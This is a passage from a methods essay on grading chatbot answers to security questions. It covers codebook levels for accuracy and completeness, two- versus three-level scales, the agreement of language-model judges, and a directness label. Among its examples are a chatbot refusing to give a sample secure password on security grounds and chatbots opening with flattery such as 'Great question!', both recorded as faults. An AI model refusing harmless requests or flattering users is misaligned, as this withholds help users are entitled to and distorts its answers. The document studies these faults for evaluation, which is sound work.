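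By this definition, between 44 and 62 percent of each model's answers were less than fully accurate. Comparing those figures with the 27 percent for GPT-4 in the security study doesn't show that the newer models knew less, because the two studies used different questions and defined "accurate" differently. A team that keeps the broader definition can have graders mark each fault as "contradicted by a source" or "doesn't work here", so that readers can separate the two kinds.

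Graders need to record omissions separately because they can do as much damage as false statements. The most frequent safety faults in the abuse study were missing warnings. In 80 cases, an answer failed to warn that changing a device or account could provoke the abuser, and in 88 it lacked advice on how to collect evidence without alerting the abuser. On a completeness scale that counts missing points, a missing warning about provoking the abuser counts the same as a missing suggestion to use a burner phone, which the researchers recorded 20 times. One solution is a separate safety label. In a field with less physical danger, it may be enough to mark some necessary points as essential and put any answer that lacks one in the bottom level.

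ChatGPT's answer to a question about oral antibiotics for MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, shows why accuracy and completeness should be graded separately. It listed some drugs that are not available by mouth and left out one of the most important oral options. The answer received 3 out of 6 for accuracy and the lowest grade for completeness. From a single overall grade, a reader could not tell whether the model had listed too much or too little.

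### Grading claims before choosing a level

Graders can list the claims in an answer, mark each one and apply a written rule to get the level, instead of choosing it from an overall impression. This is slower, but it should raise agreement on correctness, as judging single sentences did for the physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study. If the team has recorded that two of an answer's 19 claims were wrong, both in minor ways, anyone can later apply a stricter or looser rule without rereading the answer, and can compare models whose answers differ in length.

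The share of correct claims has weaknesses too. Graders have to agree where one claim ends and the next begins, and "Use a long password that you don't use anywhere else" could be one claim or two. Padding also raises the share. An answer with one error in 10 claims is 90 percent correct, and adding 10 obvious truths makes it 95 percent correct without fixing the error. An all-or-nothing level doesn't have this problem, because adding true claims can't make an imperfect answer perfect. Padding doesn't change the number of wrong claims either, so publishing how many serious and minor ones each answer has is more useful than publishing the share alone.

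Claims also differ in importance. In the stroke example, the duration mattered far more than any other claim, and an average over all claims would have hidden the failure. Claim-level marks therefore work best with a severity rule. If the budget is too small to mark every claim, graders could list only the wrong ones, which takes less writing and still distinguishes an answer with one error from an answer with many.

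### Examples in the level descriptions

Even with a careful definition, graders have to guess where borderline cases belong, and examples can reduce the guessing. In Sharma and colleagues' wording experiment, short examples brought a language model's marks slightly closer to those of human experts. The gain was 2.5 to 3.6 points out of 100 when graders could choose "partially satisfied", slightly more than when they could not. Examples may help more with a middle option because its wording leaves the most room for interpretation, but the difference is small and comes from only three systems.

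The criteria that a language model rewrote and expanded also contained examples, but they lowered agreement by 15 to 19 points when the scale included the middle option. Examples evidently help only if they fit what the criterion's author meant. The experiment measured agreement between people and a language model, not among people, and human graders may be better at ignoring a poor example. Still, it would be unwise to let a language model expand a codebook without an expert checking each change.

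The most useful examples are probably those close to a boundary, such as the worst answer that still counts as partially accurate. Trial grading should include such answers too. In the abuse study, both graders rated all 30 trial answers completely accurate, so Prakash and colleagues reported 100 percent agreement on accuracy. The graders later placed many answers in the lower levels, but the trial had not tested whether they agreed on where those levels began.

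### A specimen codebook entry

This entry is an example for general security advice, and no study used its wording. It assumes that two experts have already listed the necessary points for each question and marked as essential those a user would be unsafe without.

1. List the checkable claims in the answer. Count a repeated claim once.
2. Compare each claim with the saved sources for the question. Mark it correct, wrong or unverified, and leave unverified claims out of the accuracy level.
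3. Treat a piece of advice as a claim that it works for the problem the user described. "Use a VPN" is wrong as a remedy for spyware.
4. For each wrong claim, imagine a user who follows it. Mark the error serious if it could cost the user money, data or access to an account, lead them to break the law or put someone in danger. Mark any other error minor.
5. Check the answer against the list of necessary points. If it makes a wrong claim about a point, treat the point as covered and lower only accuracy.
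6. Choose a level for each criterion from the table.

| Level | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Fully achieved | No claim is wrong. | The answer covers every necessary point. Extra information earns nothing. |
| Partially achieved | At least one claim is wrong, but every error is minor and no more than half of the claims are wrong. | At least one point is missing, but the answer covers every essential point and at least half of all necessary points. |
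| Minimally achieved | At least one error is serious, or more than half of the claims are wrong. | An essential point is missing, or the answer covers fewer than half of the necessary points. |

Examples for graders:

- An answer recommends mixing character types and changing passwords regularly, "especially" after a possible exposure. Both rules are outdated, and the mention of exposure does not limit the second rule to the cases where it still applies. If the other claims are correct, the answer is partially accurate.
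- An answer about a lost phone covers all seven necessary points but gives a scammer's number for the mobile carrier. It is fully complete and minimally accurate.
- An answer about a lost phone leaves out only the advice to watch bank statements, which the experts did not mark as essential. It is partially complete. If it leaves out the call to the carrier, which they did mark, it is minimally complete.
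- An answer covers every necessary point in three short sentences. It is fully complete.

Graders who cannot decide between two levels should choose the lower one, write down the claim or point that caused the doubt, and bring the answer to the next team meeting.

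## Two levels, three or more: what the evidence shows

A codebook could have two levels or seven instead of three. Each added level gives graders another boundary to dispute. The labels "fully accurate" and "not fully accurate" have one boundary between them, while a seven-level scale has six, and each needs its own description and examples. But coarse labels hide real differences. With only two levels, an answer that gets a menu name wrong receives the same label as one that gives a scammer's phone number.

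Researchers have tested these arguments mostly on people who fill in questionnaires and, more recently, on language models that grade reports. Neither kind of evidence applies directly to people grading long answers.

### Survey research on response options

The best-known defence of short scales is Jacoby and Matell's 1971 paper "Three-Point Likert Scales Are Good Enough". As Sauro recounts in *Is a Three-Point Scale Good Enough?*, 360 psychology students each answered one of 18 versions of a 60-item questionnaire about values, then answered it again three weeks later. The versions had between two and 19 response options. The number of options made little difference to reliability or validity, and Jacoby and Matell concluded that two or three could be enough. But only 20 students answered each version. With so few, a true correlation of 0.8 between the two sessions could easily come out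 as 0.55 or 0.92, so the study could have missed a sizeable difference between any two versions.

In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (Preston and Colman, 2000), every respondent used every scale, which makes the comparison more sensitive. The 149 respondents, most of them students, rated five aspects of a shop or restaurant they had visited, such as promptness of service. They did this 11 times, using scales with 2 to 11 options and one from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated all the ratings. The table shows some of the results.

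| Number of options | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two sessions | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Correlation with an overall rating of the shop or restaurant | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| "Allowed you to express your feelings adequately" (0–100) | 18 | 40 | 64 | 69 | 73 | 73 | 79 |

The three-option scale was significantly less reliable than the scales with six to 11 options and no more reliable than the two-option scale, though its reliability of 0.86 is still high. The differences in the second row were not statistically significant, and short scales tend to have lower correlations anyway because their scores vary less.

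Having more than six answer options brought little benefit in an experiment described in University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019). Simms and colleagues gave questionnaires with different numbers of options to groups drawn from more than 1,300 participants. Simms's explanation for the result is that people can't distinguish finer degrees of what such questionnaires measure.

A codebook team should be careful with these results because they mostly concern whether people agree with themselves. Two graders can each be perfectly consistent and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of chatbot responses on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair of responses a second time, their ratings never moved by more than one point, but two different people were more than one point apart in 16 to 22 percent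 of comparisons.

Older studies of agreement between raters have mixed results. According to Preston and Colman's review, Bendig found in 1954 that agreement was about the same with three, five, seven or nine options and lower with 11. In a 1985 simulation by Cicchetti and colleagues, agreement rose from two options to seven and then levelled off.

Preston and Colman's scales also had words only at the two ends, "very poor" and "very good", so respondents had to decide for themselves what a 2 out of 3 meant. A codebook defines its middle level, which may well make a three-level scale more reliable than theirs was. Having to define each level also makes a seven-level scale much harder to write, since somebody has to say what separates a 4 from a 5. Whether graders can express their feelings doesn't matter when their job is to check claims against a source.

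### Averaging many items and judging one answer

The number of items probably explains much of the disagreement among survey researchers. Any scale loses some detail by rounding. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a rater sorts it perfectly into *k* equal levels, the labels preserve 1 − 1/*k*² of the variation. That is 75 percent with two levels, 89 percent with three, 96 percent with five and 98 percent with seven. Most of the possible gain comes from the first few levels, and a rater's own errors can easily outweigh the rest.

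Adding up answers to many questions can recover some of the detail lost to rounding. A person who answers 60 yes-or-no questions about the same attitude can get 61 different totals, and the rounding errors on individual questions partly cancel out. Lehmann and Hulbert (1972) replied to Jacoby and Matell on this point in *Are Three-Point Scales Always Good Enough?* By Sauro's account, they simulated scales with three to nine options and concluded that two or three are probably fine when researchers average over people and many items. They recommended at least five or six for a single item. Even with 30 items added together, six or seven options gave about half the error of three.

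A later experiment that Sauro describes fits this explanation. Lewis randomly assigned 242 people to versions of a very short usability questionnaire with three, five, seven or 11 response options. The three-option version had unacceptably low reliability, at 0.61, while the others differed little. The questionnaire had too few items for the rounding errors in the three-option version to cancel out.

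In the security-advice study, each answer received one label for accuracy, so the label is like a single questionnaire item and gives little help in deciding which of two answers is better. But the published percentage is an average across 900 answers. With 73 percent fully accurate, its standard error is only about 1.5 percentage points, which is precise enough for most purposes.

But averaging can't correct rounding that always goes in the same direction. In a questionnaire, some answers round up and others round down, so the differences can cancel out. In a codebook with a strict top level, every answer with a single trivial error moves down and none moves up, so the average stays too low however many answers the team grades.

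### Language model judges with two and three levels

Two recent studies have compared two-level and three-level grading of long reports. Sharma and colleagues, whose checklists for research requests came up earlier, had nine experts mark criteria for 303 reports. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people make 3,695 judgements about whether 12 reports contained particular pieces of knowledge. Both teams used the labels satisfied, partially satisfied and not satisfied, and compared the human labels with those of three language models.

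They measured agreement with macro-F1. For the label "satisfied", precision is the share of the model's "satisfied" labels that match the human label. Recall is the share of the human "satisfied" labels that the model also gave. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Suppose people mark 80 of 100 criteria satisfied and a model marks all 100 satisfied. Their labels match on 80 percent of the criteria, but macro-F1 is 0.44, because F1 is 0.89 for "satisfied" and 0 for "not satisfied".

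| Study | Judge model | Macro-F1, two levels | Macro-F1, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-5 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.54–0.55 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.53 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72–0.76 | 0.56–0.57 |
| Huang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.893 | 0.806 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.840 | 0.718 |
| Huang and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.865 | 0.630 |

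Agreement was higher with two levels in every case. Sharma and colleagues conclude that "partial credit introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power." Huang and colleagues cite the same pattern as their reason for scoring on two levels.

The comparison doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because nobody in either study answered a two-level question. The researchers collected three-level labels and later counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". This invented example shows the effect of merging the two labels on 100 criteria.

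| | Model: satisfied | Model: partial | Model: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: satisfied | 42 | 6 | 2 |
| Human: partial | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Human: not satisfied | 2 | 6 | 22 |

With three levels, the labels match on 72 criteria. F1 is 0.84 for "satisfied", 0.40 for "partial" and 0.73 for "not satisfied", so macro-F1 is 0.66. Merging the two lower levels turns the 12 disagreements between "partial" and "not satisfied" into matches, so the labels match on 84 criteria and macro-F1 rises to 0.84. This 18-point rise is about as large as the one in Sharma and colleagues' study, although neither the human nor the model has changed any judgements. Merging can never lower the percentage of matching labels, so the improvement is weak evidence that graders would do better with a simpler question.

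The scores also have different baselines. If all labels are equally common and a model guesses at random, macro-F1 is about 0.33 with three levels and 0.50 with two. We can roughly correct for this by rescaling each score so that guessing gets 0 and perfect agreement gets 1. The average gap between two levels and three in Sharma and colleagues' nine comparisons then shrinks from 0.19 to 0.14, so the baseline explains less than half of the gap. For DeepSeek in Huang and colleagues' study, the same correction widens the gap. These are only approximations because the real labels weren't equally common.

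DeepSeek was the second-best judge with two levels and clearly the worst with three, which suggests that it was fairly good at recognising satisfied criteria but bad at telling partial coverage from none. A team that looked only at the merged score would miss this weakness, which may not matter for a benchmark that gives no partial credit but would matter a great deal for one that does.

People had much less difficulty with the middle level. Two annotators independently labelled each of Huang and colleagues' 3,695 items, and their kappa on the original three levels was very high, at 0.841. Under the instructions, an answer partially satisfied a criterion if it covered a substantive part of the requirement but lacked an essential detail or qualification. Merely mentioning the topic didn't count. Trained people can evidently apply partial credit consistently when it is defined this way. However,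 each criterion covered a single relationship between two topics, and a whole answer about home network security would be harder to grade.

Sharma and colleagues base their claim about discriminative power on the scores of three research systems. Google's Gemini came first, OpenAI's system second and Perplexity third under both schemes, with 67.7, 66.4 and 56.6 percent with partial credit and 61.5, 59.7 and 48.7 percent without it. This is good evidence that the middle level wasn't needed to rank those three systems, but much weaker evidence that the level carries no information, since each score averages over more than 2,500 criteria and both rankings come from the same labels. A report that missed ten points entirely could look very different from one that covered half of each.

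### Choosing levels to suit the criterion

The strongest results for binary labels come from studies that also split up the task. *RubricsTree* (2026) scored the answers of AI health assistants with many small yes-or-no checks. These scores agreed with six medical experts at a kappa of 0.787, compared with 0.431 for a method that gave holistic scores. But the checks were narrower as well as binary, and either change could have raised agreement. The physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study also agreed more about correctness when they judged smaller pieces of text.

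Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested binary and ordinal labels together in *Autorubric*. They had Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 artificial chatbot conversations on six criteria and compared its labels with reference labels written by a language model. On factual accuracy, the only binary criterion, 87 percent of the labels matched exactly. On the four ordinal criteria, such as helpfulness and naturalness, 38 to 58 percent matched exactly, but 85 to 93 percent were within one level of the reference.

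Rao and Callison-Burch don't treat this result as further evidence for binary labels. Only one criterion was binary, so they can't tell whether the format made grading easier or whether factual accuracy is easier to judge than helpfulness. They advise binary labels where there is a defensible threshold and ordinal labels where the gradations are meaningful.

Agreement within one level is a generous measure and nearly useless for a three-level codebook. Two people guessing at random will be within one level of each other 52 percent of the time on a five-level scale and 78 percent of the time on a three-level scale. If they guess with the frequencies of the security study's accuracy labels, the figure is more than 98 percent, because they differ by two levels only when one chooses the top level and the other chooses the almost unused bottom level. A team with three levels should publish exact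 agreement and a table of which levels graders confused.

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) illustrates choosing the format separately for each criterion. The researchers asked people to compare chatbot messages with reference messages. In pilot studies, participants found a five-point scale more confusing for style than for content, so the researchers used five levels for content and three for style in the final version. For whether a message was reasonable, they tried finer scales and pairwise comparisons before settling on a binary label. They suspected that people see reasonableness as a yes-or-no matter and that forcing finer distinctions adds noise. A pilot like this takes little effort, but it shows which scale people find comfortable, which may not be the one they use most accurately.

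### What a fair test would need

Experiments that vary only the scale for human graders are rare. The closest recent one is *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Twelve graduate students scored the same 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, in random order, and six language models scored them too. Agreement between the average human and average model scores was highest on the 0–5 scale (0.853), followed by 0–100 (0.840) and 0–10 (0.805).

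The 0–100 scale did not have the worst agreement, as it should have if finer scales made agreement harder. The order of the scales also varied by task, and 0–10 was the best for open-ended chatbot questions. Agreement among the students themselves hardly changed between scales, at 0.94 to 0.96 for their pooled scores. Most importantly for a codebook, the students could use fractions on every scale, so someone scoring from 0 to 5 could still give 3.7. The experiment therefore tested the range of numbers and provides little evidence about the number of levels.

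Scale effects in language models may also have causes that don't apply to people. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) reports that models put many more texts in the high-toxicity category when the scale included negative numbers, apparently because they treated 0 as "not toxic". It recommends repeating an analysis on at least one other scale. This is easy with a model, but a second round of grading in the security study could have taken another six months.

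A fair comparison of two-level and three-level codebooks would give all human graders the same answers, criteria and reference sources. The researchers would randomly assign graders to one codebook or the other, with several on each so that one unusually strict person couldn't decide the result. Both groups would get equally careful definitions, examples and training. The top level would need the same boundary in both codebooks, so that "fully accurate" means the same thing to everyone.

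The researchers would then merge the lower two levels of the three-level labels and compare agreement on them with agreement among the graders who had only two levels. Both sets of labels would have two values and similar baselines, which removes the main problem with the recent comparisons. If agreement is equal, offering a middle level does not harm the judgement that matters most. If agreement is lower in the three-level group, the extra option distracts graders.

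High agreement isn't enough, since graders would agree perfectly if they called every answer accurate. Some of the answers should contain planted errors of known severity, like those Farrow and colleagues used, with plenty of borderline cases. The test could then show whether graders with a third level separate minor errors from serious ones, and how much longer they take. It would also need to be fairly large, because with 200 answers and agreement around 80 percent, a difference of less than about eight percentage points between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

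Until someone runs such a test, three levels seem the better default for accuracy and completeness, provided the bottom level has a clear meaning, such as a serious error or a missing essential point. A team can merge three levels into two later, but splitting two into three requires rereading the answers. The team should decide how to merge them before seeing the results, because the choice affects the score. In the invented example above, merging "partial" with "satisfied" instead would have lowered the macro-F1 from 0.84 to 0.81. If trial grading shows that almost no answers reach the bottom level, the team should redefine it or drop it.

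## The yes-or-no label for directness

Directness is the only yes-or-no criterion in the codebook of Prakash and colleagues, and it concerns the order of information in an answer. Moving an answer's first paragraph to the end could change this label but should not change the other three scores. Directness is also the quickest label to assign, because a grader needs only the question and the first lines of the answer, not a reference source.

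### The inverted pyramid

Newspaper reporters traditionally start with the conclusion, continue with the most important supporting facts and end with the background, so that readers who stop early still get the main point. Journalists call this order the inverted pyramid. The usability expert Jakob Nielsen recommended it for websites in the 1990s, and Prakash and colleagues cite his columns as a source for the criterion.

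The evidence in those columns is weaker than the advice suggests. Nielsen (1997), in *How Users Read on the Web*, reported that 79 percent of test users always scanned a new page and only 16 percent read it word by word. Nielsen also compared five versions of a tourism website about Nebraska. Halving the word count improved measured usability by 58 percent, a layout with bullet points by 47 percent, and neutral language by 27 percent. A version with all three changes did 124 percent better. But no version changed the order of the information, so the experiment supports short, scannable text but doesn't test whether the main point should come first.

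Nielsen justified the order in 1996 by arguing that users don't scroll and so see only the top of a page. Coding Horror's *Usability vs. Learnability* quotes his 2003 correction, that many users had since started scrolling, and disputes that the original claim was true even in 1996. The finding about scanning has held up better. A 2020 follow-up article, quoted by Parent Center Hub, found that people were still far more likely to scan a page than to read it word for word.

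A website visitor may not know whether a page covers their question, and the first lines help them decide whether to stay. A chatbot user already knows what the reply is about and may not mind a sentence of background. Prakash and colleagues didn't test how users perceived the answers. A team could test whether directness helps by moving the opening of each indirect answer to the end, giving people one version or the other at random, and measuring how quickly and correctly they act on the advice. Without such a test, the label shows only whether an answer follows a sensible writing convention, and the benefit to chatbot users is a plausible guess.

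### LLM-splaining

Prakash and colleagues coined the term "LLM-splaining" for one kind of indirectness and put it in the revised title of their paper, *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*. The term, modelled on "mansplaining", means telling users something they probably already know. For example, GPT-4 used two sentences to explain what Okta Verify is. When a user asked "Can I trust Google Password Manager?", GPT-4 began by explaining that the product is a Google feature for storing and managing passwords, although the user could already name the product and had asked for a judgement about it.

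The paper defines the term in two ways. In the introduction, the term covers only unrequested information that the user may already have, and praise such as "Great question!" is a separate kind of indirectness. In the findings, it also covers generic, encouraging or patronizing statements. The researchers recorded 260 instances across GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3, apparently using the wider definition.

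That number is a count rather than a rate. Graders marked 153 of GPT-4's answers, or 17 percent, as indirect. If each answer contributed at most one instance to the count, Gemini and Llama must have contributed at least 107, which would be about a third of their graded answers. But Gemini and Llama were graded only on questions where GPT-4 had fallen short, sometimes by being indirect, so the comparison doesn't show that they are generally less direct.

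### How much text counts as the opening

The study's definition of directness refers to the "initial text", which could mean a sentence, a paragraph or everything visible on a phone screen. Writing guides also differ on how much text counts as the opening. The Australian Government Style Manual's *Inverted pyramid structure* gives most weight to the heading and the first few lines, while West Virginia University's *Overcoming the F-pattern* tells teachers to put the most important information in the first two paragraphs. GPT-4's answer about Okta Verify might well pass if the first two paragraphs count.

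The number of sentences counted as the opening can change the published figure considerably. Suppose that in 100 answers the actual reply starts in the first sentence 80 times, in the second 8 times, in the third 6 times and later in the remaining 6. Directness is then 80 percent with a one-sentence opening, 88 percent with two sentences and 94 percent with three.

One sentence seems the best choice, mainly because graders can apply it without judging what a typical reader would put up with. It also fits the study's Google Password Manager example, where one sentence of definition was enough to illustrate the fault. Because the rule is strict, graders should also record which sentence the reply to the question starts in, so that anyone who prefers a two-sentence opening can recalculate the result without rereading the answers.

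### A decision procedure

The following procedure is a proposal, and the study's graders did not use it.

1. Before reading the answer, write down what kind of thing the question asks for: a verdict, a definition, a reason, an amount, a list or a set of steps.
2. Skip any heading and at most one courtesy, such as a greeting or praise, if it contains no information.
3. Read the next sentence. If it only introduces a list, read it together with the first item.
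4. Mark the answer direct if this text gives at least part of what the question asks for, or a warning the user needs before following the advice. It doesn't have to be correct.
5. Otherwise, find the sentence where the reply starts, record its number and mark the answer not direct. If the reply never starts, mark it "no answer".

The table applies the procedure to some hard cases. The definitions in the second and fourth rows come from GPT-4, and the refusal in the last row comes from Gemini. The other openings are invented.

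| Question | Opening | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Can I trust Google Password Manager? | "Great question! Yes, it is a safe choice for most people." | Direct |
| Can I trust Google Password Manager? | A sentence on what the product does | Not direct |
| What is malware? | "Malware is software that harms a device or steals data." | Direct |
| How do I set up Okta Verify? | Two sentences on what the app does | Not direct |
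| How do I reset my phone? | "Copy your photos first, because a reset erases them." | Direct |
| How do I reset my phone? | "It is important to keep your devices secure." | Not direct |
| Is public Wi-Fi safe? | "It depends on whether the sites you visit encrypt your data." | Direct |
| Is public Wi-Fi safe? | "It depends on several factors." | Not direct |
| How do I scan my phone for viruses? | "Is it an iPhone or an Android phone?" (and nothing more) | No answer |
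| What is an example of a secure password? | Praise, then a refusal on security grounds | No answer |

When labeling directness, graders ignore an opening "Great question!" because two words take almost no time to read. The study's wider definition of LLM-splaining counts the phrase as a fault even when the answer follows at once. Graders ignore only one courtesy, so an answer that praises the question and then remarks on how important passwords are is not direct. A team that wants to measure flattery should give it a separate label, since it can also appear in the middle or at the end of an answer.

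A warning belongs at the top of an answer if it would come too late anywhere else. Prakash and colleagues found answers that ignored the order of events, including one in which GPT-4 suggested downloading antivirus software after disconnecting the device from the internet. Similarly, a user who reads about backing up photos only after resetting the device has already lost them. In the abuse study described earlier, a user might need to know, before reading how to change a setting, that the change could provoke an abuser. A general reminder to be careful doesn't qualify, because it wouldn't change what the user does.

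Under the procedure, "it depends" counts as direct if the same sentence says what the answer depends on, because that tells the user something relevant to the decision.

A yes-or-no label for directness doesn't suit refusals or clarifying questions. If an immediate refusal counts as direct, a model that immediately refuses every question scores 100 percent. If it counts as not direct, the published figure combines late answers with missing ones. Clarifying questions are also hard to label because they are sometimes the best possible response, but graders can't see whether the conversation would have ended well if the study sends each question only once. A study can avoid these problems by counting both as "no answer" and publishing that number separately. This would have made little difference to the security study, where Prakash and colleagues found ten complete failures to respond across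 all three models. Only three were GPT-4's, and in each it had misunderstood the question. For example, when asked whether it was all right to write login credentials down, it replied that as an AI it had no credentials.

### Three-level scales for evasive answers

Researchers who study politicians and company executives have more experience with refusals and half-answers, and they often use three levels. In *SemEval-2026 Task 6*, Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) describe a competition in which 41 teams tried to recognise evasion in interviews with four US presidents. Human annotators had labelled 3,445 question-and-answer pairs for training and development. The levels, which the group introduced in 2024, are clear reply, ambivalent and clear non-reply. In *EvasionBench*, Ma, Lin and Yang (2026) label company executives' answers to financial analysts as direct, intermediate or fully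 evasive.

The two scales look interchangeable, but their definitions put some answers in different places.

| Answer | Presidential interviews | Executives' answers |
|---|---|---|
| States openly what the question asked for | Clear reply | Direct |
| Gives only part of it | Ambivalent | Intermediate |
| Ignores the question | Ambivalent | Fully evasive |
| Openly refuses | Clear non-reply | Fully evasive |

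The scale for presidents measures how open the speaker is about not answering. *PolERo* (2026), which adapts it to Romanian, defines an ambivalent response as a valid answer that allows several interpretations, yet also lists ignoring the question as a type of ambivalent response. A table in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) lists claims of ignorance and requests for clarification under clear non-reply. This order would give odd results for chatbots. A model that explained sewing patches to a user who asked about software patches would get the middle level, while one that asked which kind the user meant would get the lowest.

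Both scales also apply to the whole answer, so a reply counts wherever it appears. GPT-4's answer about Okta Verify eventually gave the steps, so it would be a clear reply on one scale and probably direct on the other. The directness label records whether the reply comes first. A three-level version could record both where the reply appears and whether there is one, using the levels "in the opening", "later" and "never". For GPT-4, perhaps three answers out of 900 would have been labeled "never", so a yes-or-no label with a separate count of non-answers serves the same purpose and needs less explanation.

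Human graders find the middle level hardest. In Thomas and colleagues' data, chance-corrected agreement was 0.97 for telling clear replies from clear non-replies, but 0.65 and 0.71 for the two pairs that included ambivalent answers. Ma and colleagues had two people label 100 answers, and ten of their 11 disagreements involved the intermediate level. If every kind of disagreement were equally likely, only about seven would have involved it, because two of the three possible kinds on such a scale include the middle level.

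Ma and colleagues' work also shows a risk of listing telltale words in a codebook. Their definition of the intermediate level names hedges such as "I think" as indicators. Yet when an analyst asked whether something was still expected to happen and an executive replied, "We do expect it to occur soon," the reference label was direct. A classifier they trained for the task labeled this answer intermediate, and labeling direct answers as intermediate made up 52 percent of its errors. It also labeled specific but non-numerical answers as direct when the question asked for an amount. Human graders had marked those answers intermediate. Writing down what kind of thing the question asks for, as in step 1, should help with both mistakes.

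The competition's winning system first sorted each answer into one of nine types, such as a partial answer or a claim of ignorance, and then used a fixed table to convert the type into one of the three levels. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.89, and four of the top seven systems worked this way. Security graders could likewise record the type of opening, such as definition, praise, generic remark, warning or reply, and let the codebook determine the label. If the team later decides to treat praise differently, it can change one line of the codebook and recalculate the labels. The evidence comes from language models, though, and people agreed less about the nine types than about the three levels, so a list for human graders should be short.

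### How often GPT-4 answered directly

The four graders agreed well on the directness label in the trial rounds, with a kappa of 0.76. GPT-4's figure was 83 percent overall, but it varied somewhat with the kind of knowledge the question required.

| Kind of question | Answers | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 164 | 89% |
| Factual | 437 | 84% |
| Procedural | 299 | 78% |
| All | 900 | 83% |

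The gap of 11 points between conceptual and procedural questions is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. It may arise because the model opens every answer with a definition, which is direct when the user wants a definition but indirect when the user wants steps. Prakash and colleagues wrote some of their questions from templates, including "What is" followed by a concept, technology or product, and a definition answers these directly. The same model would probably have scored lower for directness overall on a sample with more how-to questions.

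Differences between security topics are less certain. Answers to questions about Wi-Fi and networks were direct least often, at 70 percent, but there were only 46 such questions, and the ranking would change if a few answers had been labeled differently.

The researchers sent each question to the model with a one-line instruction that it was a helpful assistant, followed by a short exchange of greetings. Companies give their chatbots much longer instructions, which can include rules about style, so the same model might open its answers differently in a commercial app. The figure of 17 percent indirect answers therefore can't be carried over to current products. Updating it would be quick, since at 20 seconds per opening, one person could label 900 new answers in five hours.

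### Indirect openings as a warning sign

Prakash and colleagues suggest that an indirect opening could warn users about the rest of the answer. Of the 153 indirect answers, 90 (59 percent) also fell short on accuracy, completeness or relevancy. Most users can't check whether a security answer is correct, but they can easily notice when it opens with something they didn't ask about.

To judge the warning, one also needs the share of direct answers with such faults. The paper doesn't print it, but it follows from the published totals:

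1. Of the 153 indirect answers, 90 had another fault, so 63 were only indirect.
2. In all, 485 answers fell short on at least one of the four criteria. Without the 63, there were 422 with a fault in accuracy, completeness or relevancy.
3. Of those 422 answers, 90 were indirect, so 332 were direct.
4. There were 900 − 153 = 747 direct answers, and 332 of 747 is 44 percent.

| | Another fault | No other fault | Total |
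|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 90 | 63 | 153 |
| Direct | 332 | 415 | 747 |
| Total | 422 | 478 | 900 |

The 415 direct answers with no other fault match the number of perfect answers in the paper, which confirms the arithmetic.

The warning has some basis, since indirect answers had other faults 14 percentage points more often than direct ones. With samples of this size, the true difference is probably between 6 and 23 points. But the warning doesn't help a user much. The chance of a fault is 47 percent before reading the answer, 59 percent after an indirect opening and 44 percent after a direct one. Someone who distrusted only indirect answers would miss 332 of the 422 faulty ones, or 79 percent. Many of these faults may also have been small, because the top levels were strict.

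The subject of the question is a better warning of a faulty answer than an indirect opening is. For the 398 questions about a particular product, platform or company, 56 percent of the answers had a fault in accuracy, completeness or relevancy, compared with 40 percent for other questions. This gap is slightly larger than the one for directness, and the user knows what the question is about before the model answers. A user who distrusted the answers to those 398 questions would have caught about 223 of the 422 faulty answers, compared with 90 for a user who distrusted indirect openings.

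The paper's second proposed warning sign, irrelevant content, weakens in the same way. Of the 15 answers that were not fully relevant, 11 (73 percent) had another fault. The same subtraction gives 53 percent for fully relevant answers, but 15 answers are too few to say much about the difference.

Part of the link between indirectness and other faults may come from the type of question, since how-to questions received more indirect answers and also more incomplete ones. This can't explain the whole link, because the mix of question types would produce a gap of only about six points even if how-to answers were as faulty as the published percentages allow. The grading may also have contributed. Each grader assigned all four labels to an answer, and someone irritated by a patronizing first sentence may have judged the rest more severely.

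A proper test of the warning sign would have one group of graders label only the openings and another grade the answers with the openings removed, keeping any opening that contains part of the reply. If the gap remained, the graders' irritation couldn't explain it. Prakash and colleagues say that support for the warning signs is relatively low and that other researchers still need to confirm them.

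## Grader notes and how they become findings

The four labels in the security study show how often answers fell short, but a developer can't tell from them what to fix. About 230 of GPT-4's answers were partially accurate. If an answer gives an outdated password rule, better training data might help. If it describes a menu that has moved, the model could send the user to the vendor's help page instead. Graders therefore need to write down which passage was wrong and why.

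The reason is worth recording because two graders can choose the same label for different reasons. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) studied people who judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their choices. Two people who gave the same kind of reason usually chose the same label, but those who chose the same label agreed less on the reason. Similarly, two security graders might both mark the password answer partially accurate, one because of the complexity rule and the other because of the regular changes, and an agreement score would count this as a perfect match.

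### From a note to a category

In the study by Prakash and colleagues, graders wrote a note whenever an answer was less than perfect. The team later gave each of the 485 imperfect answers a short error label based on its note. They then merged labels that described similar errors and dropped those that did not recur. In this method, called inductive thematic analysis, researchers build the categories from the material instead of choosing them in advance.

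The table shows these steps for the answer to "What makes for a secure password?" The wording of the note and the error label is invented, but the other rows use the study's categories.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Note | Recommends mixed character types and regular changes. NIST no longer recommends either. |
| Error label | Outdated password rules |
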